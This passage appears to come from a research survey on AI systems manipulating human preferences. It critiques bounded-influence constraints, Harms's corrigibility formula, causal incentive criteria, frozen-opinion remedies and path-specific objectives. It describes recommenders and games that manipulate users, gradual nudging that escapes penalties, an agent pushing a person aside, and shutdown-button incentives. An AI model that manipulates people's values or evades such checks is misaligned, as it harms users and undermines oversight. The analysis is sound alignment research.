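Kanwal and Tran turn the comparison into a constraint called *bounded influence*. They accept that people's preferences change and that AI systems will play a part in changing them, and they want to limit how much a system shifts those preferences and how fast. Let θₜ be a person's preferences at step *t*, π the system's policy and π₀ the baseline policy. The influence at step *t* is the distance *d* between her average preferences under the two policies:

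Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]).

A policy is admissible only if it meets two conditions over the whole period from step 0 to step *T*:

- Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, where *B* is a budget for cumulative influence.
- Δ(*t*) ≤ δ_max for every *t*, which Kanwal and Tran introduce as a limit on the speed of change.

They leave the baseline, the distance and both limits for others to choose, and don't test the constraint on people or in simulation. The reader's numbers are enough to show some problems.

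The per-step condition limits the wrong quantity, because Δ(*t*) is the whole gap between the two courses of events at step *t*, including everything that built up before. With the never-acting baseline, the reader's gap is 0.015 after one step and 0.030 after two, so a δ_max of 0.02 rules the system out at the second step. The one-step measure with the same cap never ruled it out. If the designers raise δ_max to 0.15 to allow the gradual change, they also allow the system to cause all of it in a single step. They would even allow it to move her from 0.15 above the baseline to 0.15 below it in one step, a swing of 0.30, because a cap on the gap lets the gap change by up to twice the cap in one step.

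A real speed limit would cap how much the gap changes at each step. If *g*(*t*) is the signed gap, meaning the average preference under the system minus the average under the baseline, then |*g*(*t*) − *g*(*t* − 1)| would have to stay below the cap. For the reader this difference is always 0.015, which is under 0.02, so a speed limit alone would let the system keep influencing her until she always chose A. Designers who care about both the speed and the size of the influence need two caps, and the published condition caps only the size.

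The budget adds up the gap at every step, so it counts a lasting change again each time. The gradual route to 0.75 uses 0.015 × (1 + 2 + … + 10), or 0.825. A system that left her alone for nine steps and then moved her by the full 0.15 at the tenth would use only 0.15. Kanwal and Tran say they are concerned about large or rapid shifts, but the sudden shift uses less of the budget than the gradual one. The budget also becomes stricter as the period gets longer. A single lesson that permanently moves her preferences by 0.015 uses 0.15 over ten steps and 1.5 over a hundred, and given enough time it exceeds any fixed budget. The system can reduce that total by making her forget the lesson, which is another case of offsetting.

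The formula also averages before it measures the distance, so opposite changes can cancel, as they can in a total effect. If every reader would end up at 0.60 under the baseline, and the system moves half of them to 0.90 and half to 0.30, Δ is zero. Applying the formula to each reader separately would detect these changes, but changes could still cancel within one reader's case. If the system's first recommendation were equally likely to send her to 0.90 or to 0.30, her average would still be 0.60.

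One could instead compare whole distributions, commonly with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the readers in one distribution to turn it into the other. Kanwal and Tran mention it for comparing preferences expressed as probabilities, but one could also apply it across readers, and in the example it gives 0.30. It still doesn't detect readers trading places. If half of the readers would have ended at 0.30 and half at 0.90, and the system reverses the two groups, the distributions are identical even though every reader has moved by 0.60. To detect this, a measure has to match each reader with her counterfactual self, whom nobody can observe.

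### Harms's measure of corrigibility

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran into the baseline problem while trying to define *corrigibility*, the property of an AI system that keeps it open to correction by the person in charge of it, its *principal*. He scored a policy π by

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

*Empowerment* is how much more power the principal has under π than under the null policy π₀, in which the system does nothing. Power here means that her actions bring about what she values. In Harms's example, a queen orders her meals. She has power if her servants bring what she orders, and less if they are careless. If they ignore her orders and serve her favourite dish after reading her body language, she eats just as well but has no power.

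The other factor compares the values V that she would probably have under the two policies. It is 1 if the two distributions are the same and approaches 0 as they separate. Harms added it because a system that optimized only for empowerment might brainwash its principal into having values that were easier to empower. The factor meant to prevent manipulation therefore measures influence on her values against a baseline in which the system never acts.

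The similarity term penalises influence but doesn't forbid it. Harms suggests computing the similarity as e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how one probability distribution differs from another. If we treat the reader's chance of choosing A as the chance that she values A more, then raising it to 0.75 when it would otherwise have been 0.60 gives a similarity of about 0.95. A system would accept that reduction in similarity if it gained about 5 per cent more empowerment.

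Harms listed several faults of this factor in the post that introduced it. It discourages the system from helping people to change in ways they would endorse, even by "talking about the history of philosophy". The system might also brainwash its principal to unlearn whatever she had learned from it. A worse problem arises over longer periods. If the system did nothing, its principal would presumably switch it off and build another, and the replacement might change her values. The real system would then be under pressure to cause the same change, to match the world in which it had done nothing.

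Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI alignment, objected in the comments that the factor also stops the system from defending its principal against manipulation by others, probably even if she asks for help. Harms agreed and added that the system couldn't let her defend herself with general tools it had given her. In the extreme case, he wrote, it might manipulate her on behalf of the people who would otherwise have done so themselves.

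Suppose a propagandist is responsible for the reader's whole drift from 0.50 to 0.60, and she asks the system to filter out his messages. If it does, she stays at 0.50, which is 0.10 away from the baseline of 0.60. The system gets a perfect similarity score only if she ends up at 0.60, whether the propagandist or the system moves her there.

Dai also asked a more general question. Much of the appeal of corrigibility was that designers wouldn't have to understand human values first, but he asked how, without that understanding, we could prevent our own AI systems, or other people's, from manipulating those values. He thought there had been essentially no progress on this for years. Harms granted that his formula needs a system with at least a rough understanding of human values, so that it can avoid disrupting them. He still thought corrigibility was promising, because designers wouldn't need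 to supply that understanding in advance.

He proposed repairing the baseline with a hypothetical quantum coin. The system flips the coin every minute and, with a probability of one in 10³⁰, does nothing for that minute. Otherwise it acts as usual. The baseline is what the principal would value if the coin had just frozen the system. A freeze would almost certainly never happen in the lifetime of the universe, so nobody would have planned for it or built a replacement. Because the system has the same past in both cases, the comparison covers only what it does now.

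This deals with the replacement and makes it much easier to help someone who wants protection. The penalty for filtering the propagandist's messages is 0.01 a step instead of 0.10 at the end, and Harms says the system could now build its principal a secure fortress if she asked for one. The penalty for an hour's talk about philosophy is also small, provided that no single minute changes her much.

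But the frozen minute is a one-step baseline, and it lets gradual manipulation escape most of the penalty for the same reason. The reduction is especially large with the divergence in Harms's suggested formula, which grows with the square of the shift when shifts are small. Against the never-acting baseline, taking the reader from 0.60 to 0.75 gave a similarity of 0.95. If the same shift is made in ten nudges, each measured against the one-step baseline, the product of the ten similarities is about 0.995. Cutting each nudge into ten smaller ones would reduce the penalty roughly tenfold again, and further cuts could bring it arbitrarily close to zero. A system that acts gradually enough can therefore take its principal almost anywhere with almost no penalty, while delivering a true and shocking piece of news in one minute is heavily penalized.

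Harms has since told readers to discard the formula because he found that his definition of power could reward a system for ruining the world. Correcting that error would not fix the problem with the baseline.

Another commenter on the post suggested giving each instruction its own allowance of influence. A system asked to teach philosophy would consider different ways of doing so and choose one with an ordinary amount of influence on the pupil, without steering her or trying to leave her opinions untouched. This is close to using a human tutor as the baseline, and it seems the most sensible of the proposals because it allows a philosophy lesson to change people more than a weather report does. Harms liked it but worried about how a system would use the allowance. He imagined a propagandist who gives resources to any AI system that brainwashes its principal into holding certain values. A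 system allowed to influence its pupil by the usual amount could use that influence to promote the propagandist's values in exchange for resources, and still stay within the allowance.

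## How can one tell whether a system has an incentive to influence people?

Measuring influence against a baseline requires predicting what people would have come to want without the system. A test for incentives often doesn't need that prediction. It checks whether the system can score well on its objective by changing people. Designers can sometimes work this out from a causal diagram before they build the system.

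Carey and colleagues take their example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that a feed rewarded for clicks will change its readers in ways that make their clicks easier to predict. They suggest that emotional readers may be easier to predict. If so, the feed gains from making readers emotional, even if nobody at the company wants that.

### Decisions, utilities and everything else

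A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph with three kinds of variable. *Decisions* are what the system chooses, *utilities* are the numbers it is supposed to maximise, and all other variables, such as a reader's opinion, are *structure* variables. No arrow leaves a utility, and the arrows never form a loop. An arrow into a structure variable or a utility stands for a direct effect, as in any causal graph. An arrow into a decision means the system can observe that variable before it chooses.

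The diagram contains no numbers, so to compute anything, one must add a structural function for every variable except the decision, and a probability distribution for the background terms. The system supplies the decision's function, which is its policy π. With a policy added, the model is an ordinary causal model with an expected utility. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

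Carey and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable *X* as follows. For every optimal policy π\*, there must be some set of observations *o* that the system could actually make, and some alternative decision *d*, such that

E[*U*(*X*_d) | *o*] ≠ E[*U* | *o*].

Both sides assume the system follows π\*. The right side is the utility it then expects. The left side is the utility it would expect if it still made its optimal decision but *X* took the value it would have had under *d*. If the two sides differ, the system's expected utility depends partly on how its decision affects *X*.

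In the example of the football report and the partisan column, the optimal policy is to show the column, which gets 36 clicks from a hundred readers. If those readers had instead held the opinions they would have had after reading the football report, the column would have got 24 clicks. Because the two numbers differ, the system has an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

The definition holds the optimal decision fixed, which also determines which indirect effect counts. Suppose partisans clicked on the column with probability 0.2 and moderates with probability 0.1. The column would get 14 clicks and the football 20, so the recommender would show the football. Partisans and moderates click on football equally often, so their opinions don't affect the score and the recommender has no incentive to influence them.

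The phrase "every optimal policy" matters when two options tie. If the football also got 36 clicks, a recommender could get the most clicks possible without changing anybody's mind, so by the definition it would have no incentive to influence people. But it could equally well pick the column, and then 12 of its 36 clicks would come from changed opinions.

Whether a system has an incentive to influence people also depends on what it can observe. Suppose readers whose opinions haven't changed click on a column with probability 0.5, and on the football with probability 0.2. The column persuades half of the readers, who then click on it with probability 0.7, and irritates the other half, who then click with probability 0.3. A recommender that can't tell the two halves apart expects 0.5 clicks per reader whether opinions change or not, so it has no incentive. If it can tell them apart, it still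 shows everyone the column, since even 0.3 is better than 0.2. But within each half, expected clicks now depend on whether opinions change, so it has an incentive under the definition, even though its behaviour and its effect on readers are the same as before.

The irritated half also shows how broad the definition is. The recommender loses clicks by irritating those readers, yet the difference between 0.3 and 0.5 would be enough by itself for an incentive. Carey and colleagues explain that such a system would either benefit from controlling the variable or lose from being unable to control it. This is a reasonable use of "incentive", but finding one doesn't show which direction the system would gain from pushing people in.

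### A path through the person

Nobody needs these numbers to rule an incentive out. Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if arrows lead from the decision to *X* and on from *X* to a utility:

*D* → … → *X* → … → *U*.

This criterion is *sound*, meaning that it never rules out an incentive that exists. If no path leads from *D* to *X*, *X* is the same whatever the system decides, so replacing *X* with *X*_d changes nothing and the two sides of the definition are equal. If no path leads from *X* to a utility, changing *X* does not affect the score, and the two sides are again equal. Neither argument depends on the model's functions or probabilities, so the conclusion holds for every model that fits the diagram.

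The criterion is also *complete*, meaning that it rules out an incentive for every variable where the arrows alone are enough to do so. To prove this, Carey and colleagues take any diagram that contains such a path and construct a model in which the incentive exists. The system chooses 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is 0. Choosing 1 is optimal because the 1 is copied through *X* to *U*. If *X* instead takes the value it would have had after a choice of 0, *U* falls to 0. The two sides of the definition are therefore 1 and 0, and because they differ, the incentive exists.

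A diagram "admits" an incentive if the incentive exists in at least one model compatible with the diagram, but that model may not describe the actual readers. For example, someone drawing the diagram cautiously would include an arrow from opinion to click, but if partisans and moderates turned out to click equally often, there would be no incentive. An incentive also counts however small it is, even if acting on it increases clicks by only one per million readers. The definition concerns optimal policies, and a badly trained recommender may never learn that columns change readers' opinions.

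The criterion is more informative when it finds no path, but that finding depends on which arrows were left out of the model. Omitting an arrow from opinion to click assumes that opinion has no direct effect on clicks, and observing the system's behaviour may not be enough to check this. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) refers to a result that some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model. The same problem arose with the frightened and the resolved Jones, who behaved identically in every experiment but for different reasons.

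### Control, response and impact

Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), gives the current version of the theory. It compares the instrumental control incentive with *value of control*, a much older idea from decision analysis. Value of control is how much more a decision-maker could earn by setting a variable directly. Suppose a player earns 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed, and 0 otherwise. She expects to earn 0.5 without seeing the coin and would earn 1 if she could place it herself, so control of the coin is worth 0.5 to her. But she has no instrumental control incentive, because her guess does not affect the coin. Similarly, a feed might get more clicks if its readers lost their jobs and had more free time, but that gives it no incentive to make them unemployed unless its posts can do so.

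A system can also have an incentive to influence people when the value of control is zero. Suppose a feed already turns every reader into a partisan who clicks on everything, while moderates click less. The feed would gain nothing from setting opinions directly, so its value of control is zero, even though many of its clicks depend on opinions it changed. Value of control is therefore a poor test for interference, since it can be zero when a system already influences people as well as it needs to.

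A variable has a *response incentive* if it influences the system's choice under every optimal policy. Carey's example is a model that predicts university grades from a student's high school and gender. In his hypothetical group of students, race affects which school a student attended, the school affects her education and so her grade, and gender affects neither. An optimal model may need to use the school. If so, race influences its predictions and has a response incentive. Gender doesn't have one, although the model observes it, because it adds no information about the grade.

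The graphical criterion for response incentives follows the same reasoning. One first deletes the arrow into the decision from every observation that can't provide further information about the utility once the decision and the other observations are known. The diagram admits a response incentive on any variable that still has a path to the decision.

A recommender with a response incentive on a reader's existing opinion is doing ordinary personalisation. A betting app that responds to signs of addiction looks worse. Designers want systems to have a response incentive on an instruction to switch off, and Carey's separate work on shutdown games depends on systems responding to such instructions.

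The thesis also introduces *impact incentives*, which cover any influence that results from optimal behaviour, whether it helps the system reach its objective or is only a side effect. A system with an instrumental control incentive therefore always has an impact incentive too, but it can have an impact incentive alone. The European AI Act makes a similar distinction when it covers both techniques that aim to distort people's behaviour and techniques that only have that effect. The aim corresponds to the instrumental control incentive, and Carey proves that the same graphical criterion applies to *intent*. Under the definition used, a system intends to influence something if that influence is the reason its policy is optimal.

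The table shows what the diagram allows for a recommender that observes a reader's opinion and then chooses a post. In the last row, the recommender's reward is the number of clicks a model predicts from the opinion she held before seeing the post.

| Variable | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive | Response incentive | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion before the post | Possible | No | Possible | No |
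| Opinion after the post, with real clicks as the reward | Possible | Possible | No | Possible |
| Opinion after the post, with predicted clicks as the reward | No | No | No | Possible |

### Cats, pandas and frozen opinions

As a remedy, Carey and colleagues propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. For opinion to have an instrumental control incentive, posts must affect opinions and opinions must affect the reward. They concede that designers can't do much about the first condition, but designers choose the reward. If the reward depends only on a fixed copy of the reader's original opinion, no path leads from her later opinion to the reward, and the criterion rules the incentive out.

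Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman examined this remedy in detail in *Counterfactual control incentives*. In the comments on their post, Koen Holtman, who works on similar methods, gave an example in which the remedy works. A recommender chooses a sequence of five posts in advance, and each post ends with a link to the next. If the user doesn't click on a link, she leaves the site. The user clicks on a link to a cat post with probability 0.5. She clicks on the first link to a panda post with probability 0.4, but doing so changes her opinion of pandas, and she then always clicks on later panda links.

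The expected numbers of clicks are:

- five cat posts: 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97
- five panda posts: 0.4 × 5 = 2.0
- five panda posts, with her opinion of pandas frozen: 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66

A recommender rewarded for real clicks shows pandas, because they bring 2.0 clicks and cats bring only 0.97. If its reward is instead calculated as though the user's opinions stayed fixed, pandas are worth only 0.66, so it shows cats. Holtman calls this a type of myopia, which makes the recommender do less to change the user's opinion than it would need to do to get the most clicks. As a result, the company loses just over half its clicks.

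The remedy works here because pandas are a poor choice until they have changed the user's mind. If the first panda link had a probability of 0.6, the frozen score for pandas would be about 1.38, and the recommender would show them anyway, just as it showed the partisan column. Holtman also points out that if every available post changes opinions, the user's opinions will change whatever the recommender shows. He adds that this could still lead to a vicious cycle if the posts are "particularly stupid and viral".

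Designers also have to build a model that predicts clicks without including the effects of changed opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest either assuming that posts are independent of each other or learning from data in which each user saw only one post.

The first can fail in Holtman's own example. Suppose the company has already shown the panda sequence to 100 users, and 40 of them clicked the first link. Those 40 then saw four more links each and clicked all 160. The panda links got 200 clicks from 260 showings, a rate of 0.77. A model that treats the posts as independent will take 0.77 as the appeal of any panda post and predict about 2.4 clicks for the panda sequence, so the recommender will show pandas. The diagram still has no path from changed opinions to the reward, but the click rate used by the model already includes the effect of those opinions.

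The second way gives the right rate, 0.4, because it counts only the first link. Holtman agrees that it would work but thinks it would leave little data to learn from, which might make the recommendations much worse. Real recommenders also have too few clicks from most users to model each one separately, so they pool data from many people. Pooling makes it hard to separate what a user thought before a series of posts from what she thought afterwards.

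The company also has to decide when to freeze the user's opinions. If it updates its model of her after every post while still rewarding the recommender for the whole sequence, her new fondness for pandas counts as her original opinion from the second post onwards. The panda sequence is then worth 2.0 again, and the incentive returns. To avoid this, the company has to freeze her opinions before the first decision that the reward covers. A recommender rewarded for ten years of use would have to predict an adult's clicks from the opinions she held as a teenager.

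### The longsword and the mace

The click rate of 0.77 was misleading because it combined the appeal of panda posts with the effect of earlier ones. Armstrong and Gorman argue that freezing can fail even when a system measures the relevant variables separately. Their example is a mobile game that sells weapons to its players. The game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, decides the weapon was the reason, and buys one. Armstrong and Gorman cite a patent for this trick.

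Freezing works in the first example. The game sells a plain longsword for, say, €2 and a flashy sword for €10. The two are equally good, and the new player knows it. If the game matches her with a skilled opponent who has a longsword, she learns that swords are useful and buys the longsword. If the opponent has the flashy sword, she learns the same thing but also comes to overrate the flashy sword, and buys that. A system rewarded for sales will therefore choose the opponent with the flashy sword.

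Suppose the designers instead reward the system for the purchases that a model predicts from the player's original ranking of the weapons. She had ranked the two swords equally, so the model predicts that she will buy the cheaper one after either match. Either match then gives the system a reward of €2, so it gains nothing by misleading her.

In the second case, the flashy weapon is a mace. It is still no better than the longsword, but it takes different skills, and a player starts to learn those skills when she watches a strong opponent use it. The choice of opponent now changes both her ranking of the weapons and her skills.

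The system's records contain two kinds of player. Those who met a longsword still have their original ranking, have some skill with swords, and spend €2. Those who met a mace overrate the mace, have some skill with maces, and spend €10. To work out the reward for a mace match with the ranking frozen, the model has to predict what a player with mace skills but her original ranking would buy, and the records contain no such player.

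Two rules fit the records perfectly. Under the first, players buy the weapon they overrate, or the cheaper one if they overrate neither. The missing player then spends €2, and freezing the rankings works as intended. Under the second, players buy the weapon they are learning to use, so the missing player spends €10. A model that has learned the second rule doesn't use the rankings, so freezing them has no effect, and the system keeps matching new players with maces.

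More records of the same kind wouldn't help. A large enough game might include a few players who picked up mace skills without changing their ranking, but Armstrong and Gorman warn that these players are likely to be odd. They imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it is beautiful. The system would then base its treatment of all players on what the artist did. They expect this problem whenever the frozen variable shares information with one that isn't frozen.

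Holtman thought Armstrong and Gorman had set the problem up strangely, and he couldn't tell whether the wrong lay in maximising sales or in manipulating the ranking. He also objected to their diagram. They had added skill as a separate variable, but the choice of opponent could affect purchases only through skill and ranking. Holtman drew an arrow linking skill and ranking, kept a direct arrow from opponent to purchase for all other effects, and then froze both skill and ranking. The mace match then no longer gains anything from either. But the system could still increase sales by other routes, such as choosing an opponent who is sure to win and steal everything the player owns, so that she has to buy replacements. Designers could find and freeze these routes one by one, but each time the system would get worse at increasing sales. Holtman observed that picking opponents with a random number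 generator would be less cumbersome.

He also notes that a path through a variable and a single arrow that skips it make the same predictions, so the number of variables to draw depends on the level of detail one chooses. Armstrong and Gorman's first diagram of the game had an arrow straight from opponent to purchase, where they later added skill. The first diagram was therefore less detailed rather than mistaken, but the missing detail matters because designers can't freeze a variable they haven't thought of.

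### Side effects and proxies

Carey's group replied that they agreed with much of the criticism. They wrote that a system with no control incentive on a variable may still change it as a side effect, especially if the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. They meant the concept to capture the system's instrumental goals, the things it would change as a means to its objective. To make this clearer, they had renamed it from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive".

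Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than that. When two variables share information, a system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the one the designers froze, which defeats the purpose of freezing it. The exchange ended with the group agreeing that there might be "some interesting subtleties" there.

Armstrong seems right about this, as the panda example helps to show. With a first-click probability of 0.6, the recommender would choose pandas even if they had never changed anybody's opinion. The change is a side effect, and it is acceptable if influence that nobody aimed at rarely does harm, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. The mace match is different if players in fact buy whatever they overrate. In that case, the records contain €10 sales only because earlier players came to overrate the mace and bought it, and the system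 learned from those sales that mace matches make money. The system has no incentive to influence the frozen ranking, but it manipulates the ranking because doing so led to sales in the past.

None of this contradicts the theorem. A system that has learned the second rule has an instrumental control incentive on skill, and anyone who includes skill in the diagram will find the path. But a system with no incentive to change the ranking may still try to change it in practice. Carey and colleagues warned of this in the paper that proposed the remedy, writing that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable can act as a proxy for it.

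The criterion is better at identifying a possible incentive to influence people than at ruling one out. If a feed's reward depends on clicks that users make after its posts have affected their opinions, the diagram will show a path from the posts through opinion to the reward. The company would then have to show that the effect is negligible. A diagram with no such path is much weaker evidence that the incentive is absent, because the trained system may be using a variable that the diagram omits.

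Designers could sometimes find out which rule a system should have learned. They could give randomly chosen players a short lesson with the mace, without a humiliating defeat, and see what they buy. If the lesson doesn't change their ranking, these are the players missing from the records, and a model trained on their purchases can separate skill from ranking. This might work for weapons, but it would be much harder for political opinions, because few lessons could change what people know about a subject without also changing what they think about it.

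## How do path-specific objectives block a channel of influence?

Farquhar and colleagues generalized the remedy of holding readers' opinions fixed in the reward to systems that act many times in a row. They train a system on a *path-specific objective*, which counts only the effects of an action that travel along permitted causal paths. The system may still change people, but changing them doesn't raise its score.

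### Delicate and robust states

The method divides the state of the world into two parts. The *robust* part, *S*, contains things that designers know how to reward, such as how much bandwidth a feed's videos use. The *delicate* part, *Z*, contains things that are hard to write a reward for and easily harmed by deliberate influence, such as a reader's political beliefs.

A reward can be hard to write for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of political beliefs, or the designers may not trust themselves to write one. Rewarding a trading system for moving a share price may be illegal. If the delicate part is the reward mechanism itself, a system that tampers with it may escape the penalty for tampering. Designers also sometimes want a system to keep to a role, as a judge applies the law without weighing the political consequences.

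It isn't enough to leave *Z* out of the reward, since a feed rewarded only for clicks still gains by changing opinions.

Removing that gain protects people only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

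### Scoring an action in two worlds

To score an action *a*, the designers choose a default action ā and work out how the delicate part of the world would develop if the system took ā. They then work out the total reward if the system took *a* while the delicate part developed as it would have under ā. The score is

*U*(*a*, *Z*(ā)).

This is a *nested counterfactual* because it uses the answer to one what-if question, *Z*(ā), in another. Both calculations assume a policy for the system's later steps, so that the objective scores only the present decision.

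When the football report is the default, the partisan column again scores 24 and the football report scores 20, because the 12 clicks the column gains by changing opinions don't count.

A system that acts repeatedly can also influence the delicate part indirectly. For example, a post may lead a reader to follow an account, which changes her opinions over the following months. Farquhar and colleagues therefore cut every arrow into the delicate part from the system's actions and from the robust part, starting at the current step. They keep the arrows out of the delicate part, so opinions still affect clicks, but the opinions take their default values. This follows Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect, in which a variable receives new values along the permitted arrows and default values along the others.

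By the main proposition, no path leads from the action to *Z* after the cuts, so the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on *Z*. The proposition also establishes that the path-specific effect of *a* on total reward equals the score above minus the expected reward under ā. The expected reward under ā is the same for every action, so subtracting it doesn't change which action scores best. A system trained to do well on the score therefore has the incentives shown in the cut diagram, although it still acts in the real world, where the influences cut from the diagram remain.

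### Estimating the default

Designers can't observe *Z*(ā), so they have to estimate it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways, each of which can be applied to the reader whose chance of choosing article A starts at 0.50 and would reach 0.60 without the system.

- A *policy baseline* simulates what would happen to her under a policy that the designers trust, such as random recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
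- A *state baseline* uses a rule for how her preferences develop, such as a rise of 0.01 a step, without simulating any policy.
- A *fixed state* keeps her preferences where they are now, at 0.50. This works if the designers can record them and expect little change.

If the designers instead use the preferences she would have under the system itself, they are doing ordinary training again. Whichever method they use, the estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being scored. Otherwise, the system again has an incentive to influence her preferences.

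A penalty for distance from the reader's starting point gives the system a reason to hold her preferences at 0.50, but a path-specific score with her preferences fixed at 0.50 doesn't, because it is calculated with 0.50 whatever happens to her actual preferences. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, explain that avoiding this incentive is often preferable because people should remain free to change their preferences in response to good arguments or evidence.

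### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method on an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long route, it arrives too late. The short route is faster, but a person is standing on it, next to a river.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Earn 1 and finish | Earn 1 and finish |
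| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Earn 10 and finish |
| Push the person | The person falls into the river; earn 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate, so it uses a fixed value for that position when it scores a push. It assumes the person will still be on the path afterwards, blocking the short way, so it takes the long way and earns 1.

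If the person is already in the river, the fixed position is "river", and the agent takes the open path and earns 10. Farquhar and colleagues also tried an agent that had a one in ten chance of acting randomly at each step. It sometimes pushed the person by accident and then used the short way, so it earned 1.43 on average.

In this example, the agent doesn't use the person as a means. It has no reason to push them, but its objective doesn't penalize pushing either. By the published payoffs, pushing the person and then taking the long way also scores 1, so something like a small penalty for delay has to break the tie. If a push earned as little as 0.01 by itself, the agent would push, find the path open and collect the 10. A path-specific agent also has no reason to pull the person out of the river.

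The moral doctrine of double effect also treats harm used as a means more strictly than harm that is a side effect. But it requires the good to be worth the harm. A path-specific objective has no such condition, because the harm doesn't appear in the score.

The choice of default action also matters. If the designers had made pushing the default, every action would be scored as if the person were about to be in the river. Trying the blocked path would score 10, because the path should be clear a moment later, and pushing would also score 10. The agent might walk into the person forever or push him in, depending on how it broke the tie.

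### The simulated recommender

An agent can safely use a path it opened by accident only if training credits each decision with its own reward alone. If training also credited the reward of 10 to the push that opened the path, the agent would learn to push. Krueger and colleagues showed that training can credit earlier decisions in this way even when designers try to prevent it.

*Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs. A recommender causes it by changing what its users like or which users stay. Its incentive to do so is *hidden* if the recommender doesn't learn to act on it, for example because training rewards it only for the next click.

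To test whether such incentives stay hidden, Krueger and colleagues used a game in which a learner repeatedly cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, much as a feed might give up a click today to get a reader who clicks more tomorrow. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should defect, and simple learners did. The researchers then kept the reward the same but added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Learners that had just cooperated had higher rewards, so they were more likely to be copied, and large populations often learned to cooperate. Q-learning, another standard method, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs without copying.

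Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news recommender, which Farquhar and colleagues used with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the simulation draws users, with loyal types more likely to appear, and a recommender picks an article for each. Users click according to their preferences. Clicking makes them more loyal, and seeing an article makes them like that type of article more. The recommenders learn from clicks, and every ten steps population-based training replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best.

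Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust. They changed only the score used to decide which recommenders get copied, calculating it as if preferences had followed a default course. They tried all three kinds of baseline for that course: preferences fixed at their starting values, preferences as they would be after random recommendations, and preferences that follow a rule by which each user's favourite type becomes slightly more popular at each step.

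Across 100 random seeds, all three reduced the drift in preferences by the end of training, though the policy baseline did so slightly more than the others. They were about as accurate as the ordinary recommenders and took less than 15 per cent longer to train. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended.

However, preferences still drifted under every version, and even when recommendations were random. In this simulation, users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows a user the same type of article, which strengthens her taste for it even though the recommender isn't rewarded for changing her preferences.

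A path-specific objective removes only the influence that occurs because it is rewarded. Other influence can still do harm, so stability is a separate requirement. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who happens to be most interested in articles that would radicalise her. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise her would still show them. A related problem arises in Armstrong and Gorman's game, where the system learns to mislead players because their frozen rankings share information with their skills.

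One bad result can show that something is unstable, but no experiment can rule out every harmful side effect. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand many competing influences. The experiment on X gives this idea mixed support, because opinions on several issues moved while party loyalty didn't detectably change. X's algorithm would have affected these users just as much without any incentive to change them. Stability probably has to be tested separately for each protected variable.

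### What the designers must know

No experiment, however large, can identify these path-specific effects over more than one time step. The difficulty arises when one variable affects the reward by both a permitted and a forbidden route. Suppose the robust part records whether a reader follows a partisan account, and the delicate part records her opinion. Following the account affects her clicks both directly, which is permitted, and through her opinion, which is forbidden.

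Suppose also that 50 readers in 100 follow the account after each of two posts. Everyone who follows it becomes partisan, and a reader clicks only if she both follows the account and is partisan. The same 50 readers might follow it after either post, or one half might follow it after the first post and the other half after the second. Every experiment gives the same results in both cases, with 50 followers, 50 partisans and 50 clicks after each post.

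To score the second post with the first as the default, the designers must combine whether each reader follows the account after the second post with what she believes after the first. If the same readers follow the account after either post, the score is 50 clicks. If different readers follow it after each post, nobody both follows the account and holds partisan opinions, so the score is 0. In a simulation, the designers can find out which case holds by rerunning the same reader with a different post, but with real people they have to make assumptions.

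Someone also has to draw the graph and choose its variables, which Farquhar and colleagues say is difficult when "it is unclear how to carve up reality". The designers need at least partial observations of the delicate part. If that part consists of beliefs, the designers may have to infer those beliefs from the same clicks the system is trying to increase.

Deciding what counts as delicate is a moral choice. Farquhar and colleagues considered it acceptable to build loyalty by giving users good service, so they left loyalty in the robust part. But in the simulation, loyalty only means how likely someone is to use the platform. Someone worried about compulsive scrolling would want to protect loyalty first, and the same algorithm would then have to ignore the benefits of keeping people online.

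### Earlier ways to ignore a channel

The basic idea predates this framework. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised a suggestion by Chris Olah that a system should choose its actions as though they had no effect on some variable. In one example, the variable is whether anyone presses a shutdown button. The system can shut down at once, press the button itself and shut down, make ten paperclips and have the button pressed, or destroy the button and make nine.

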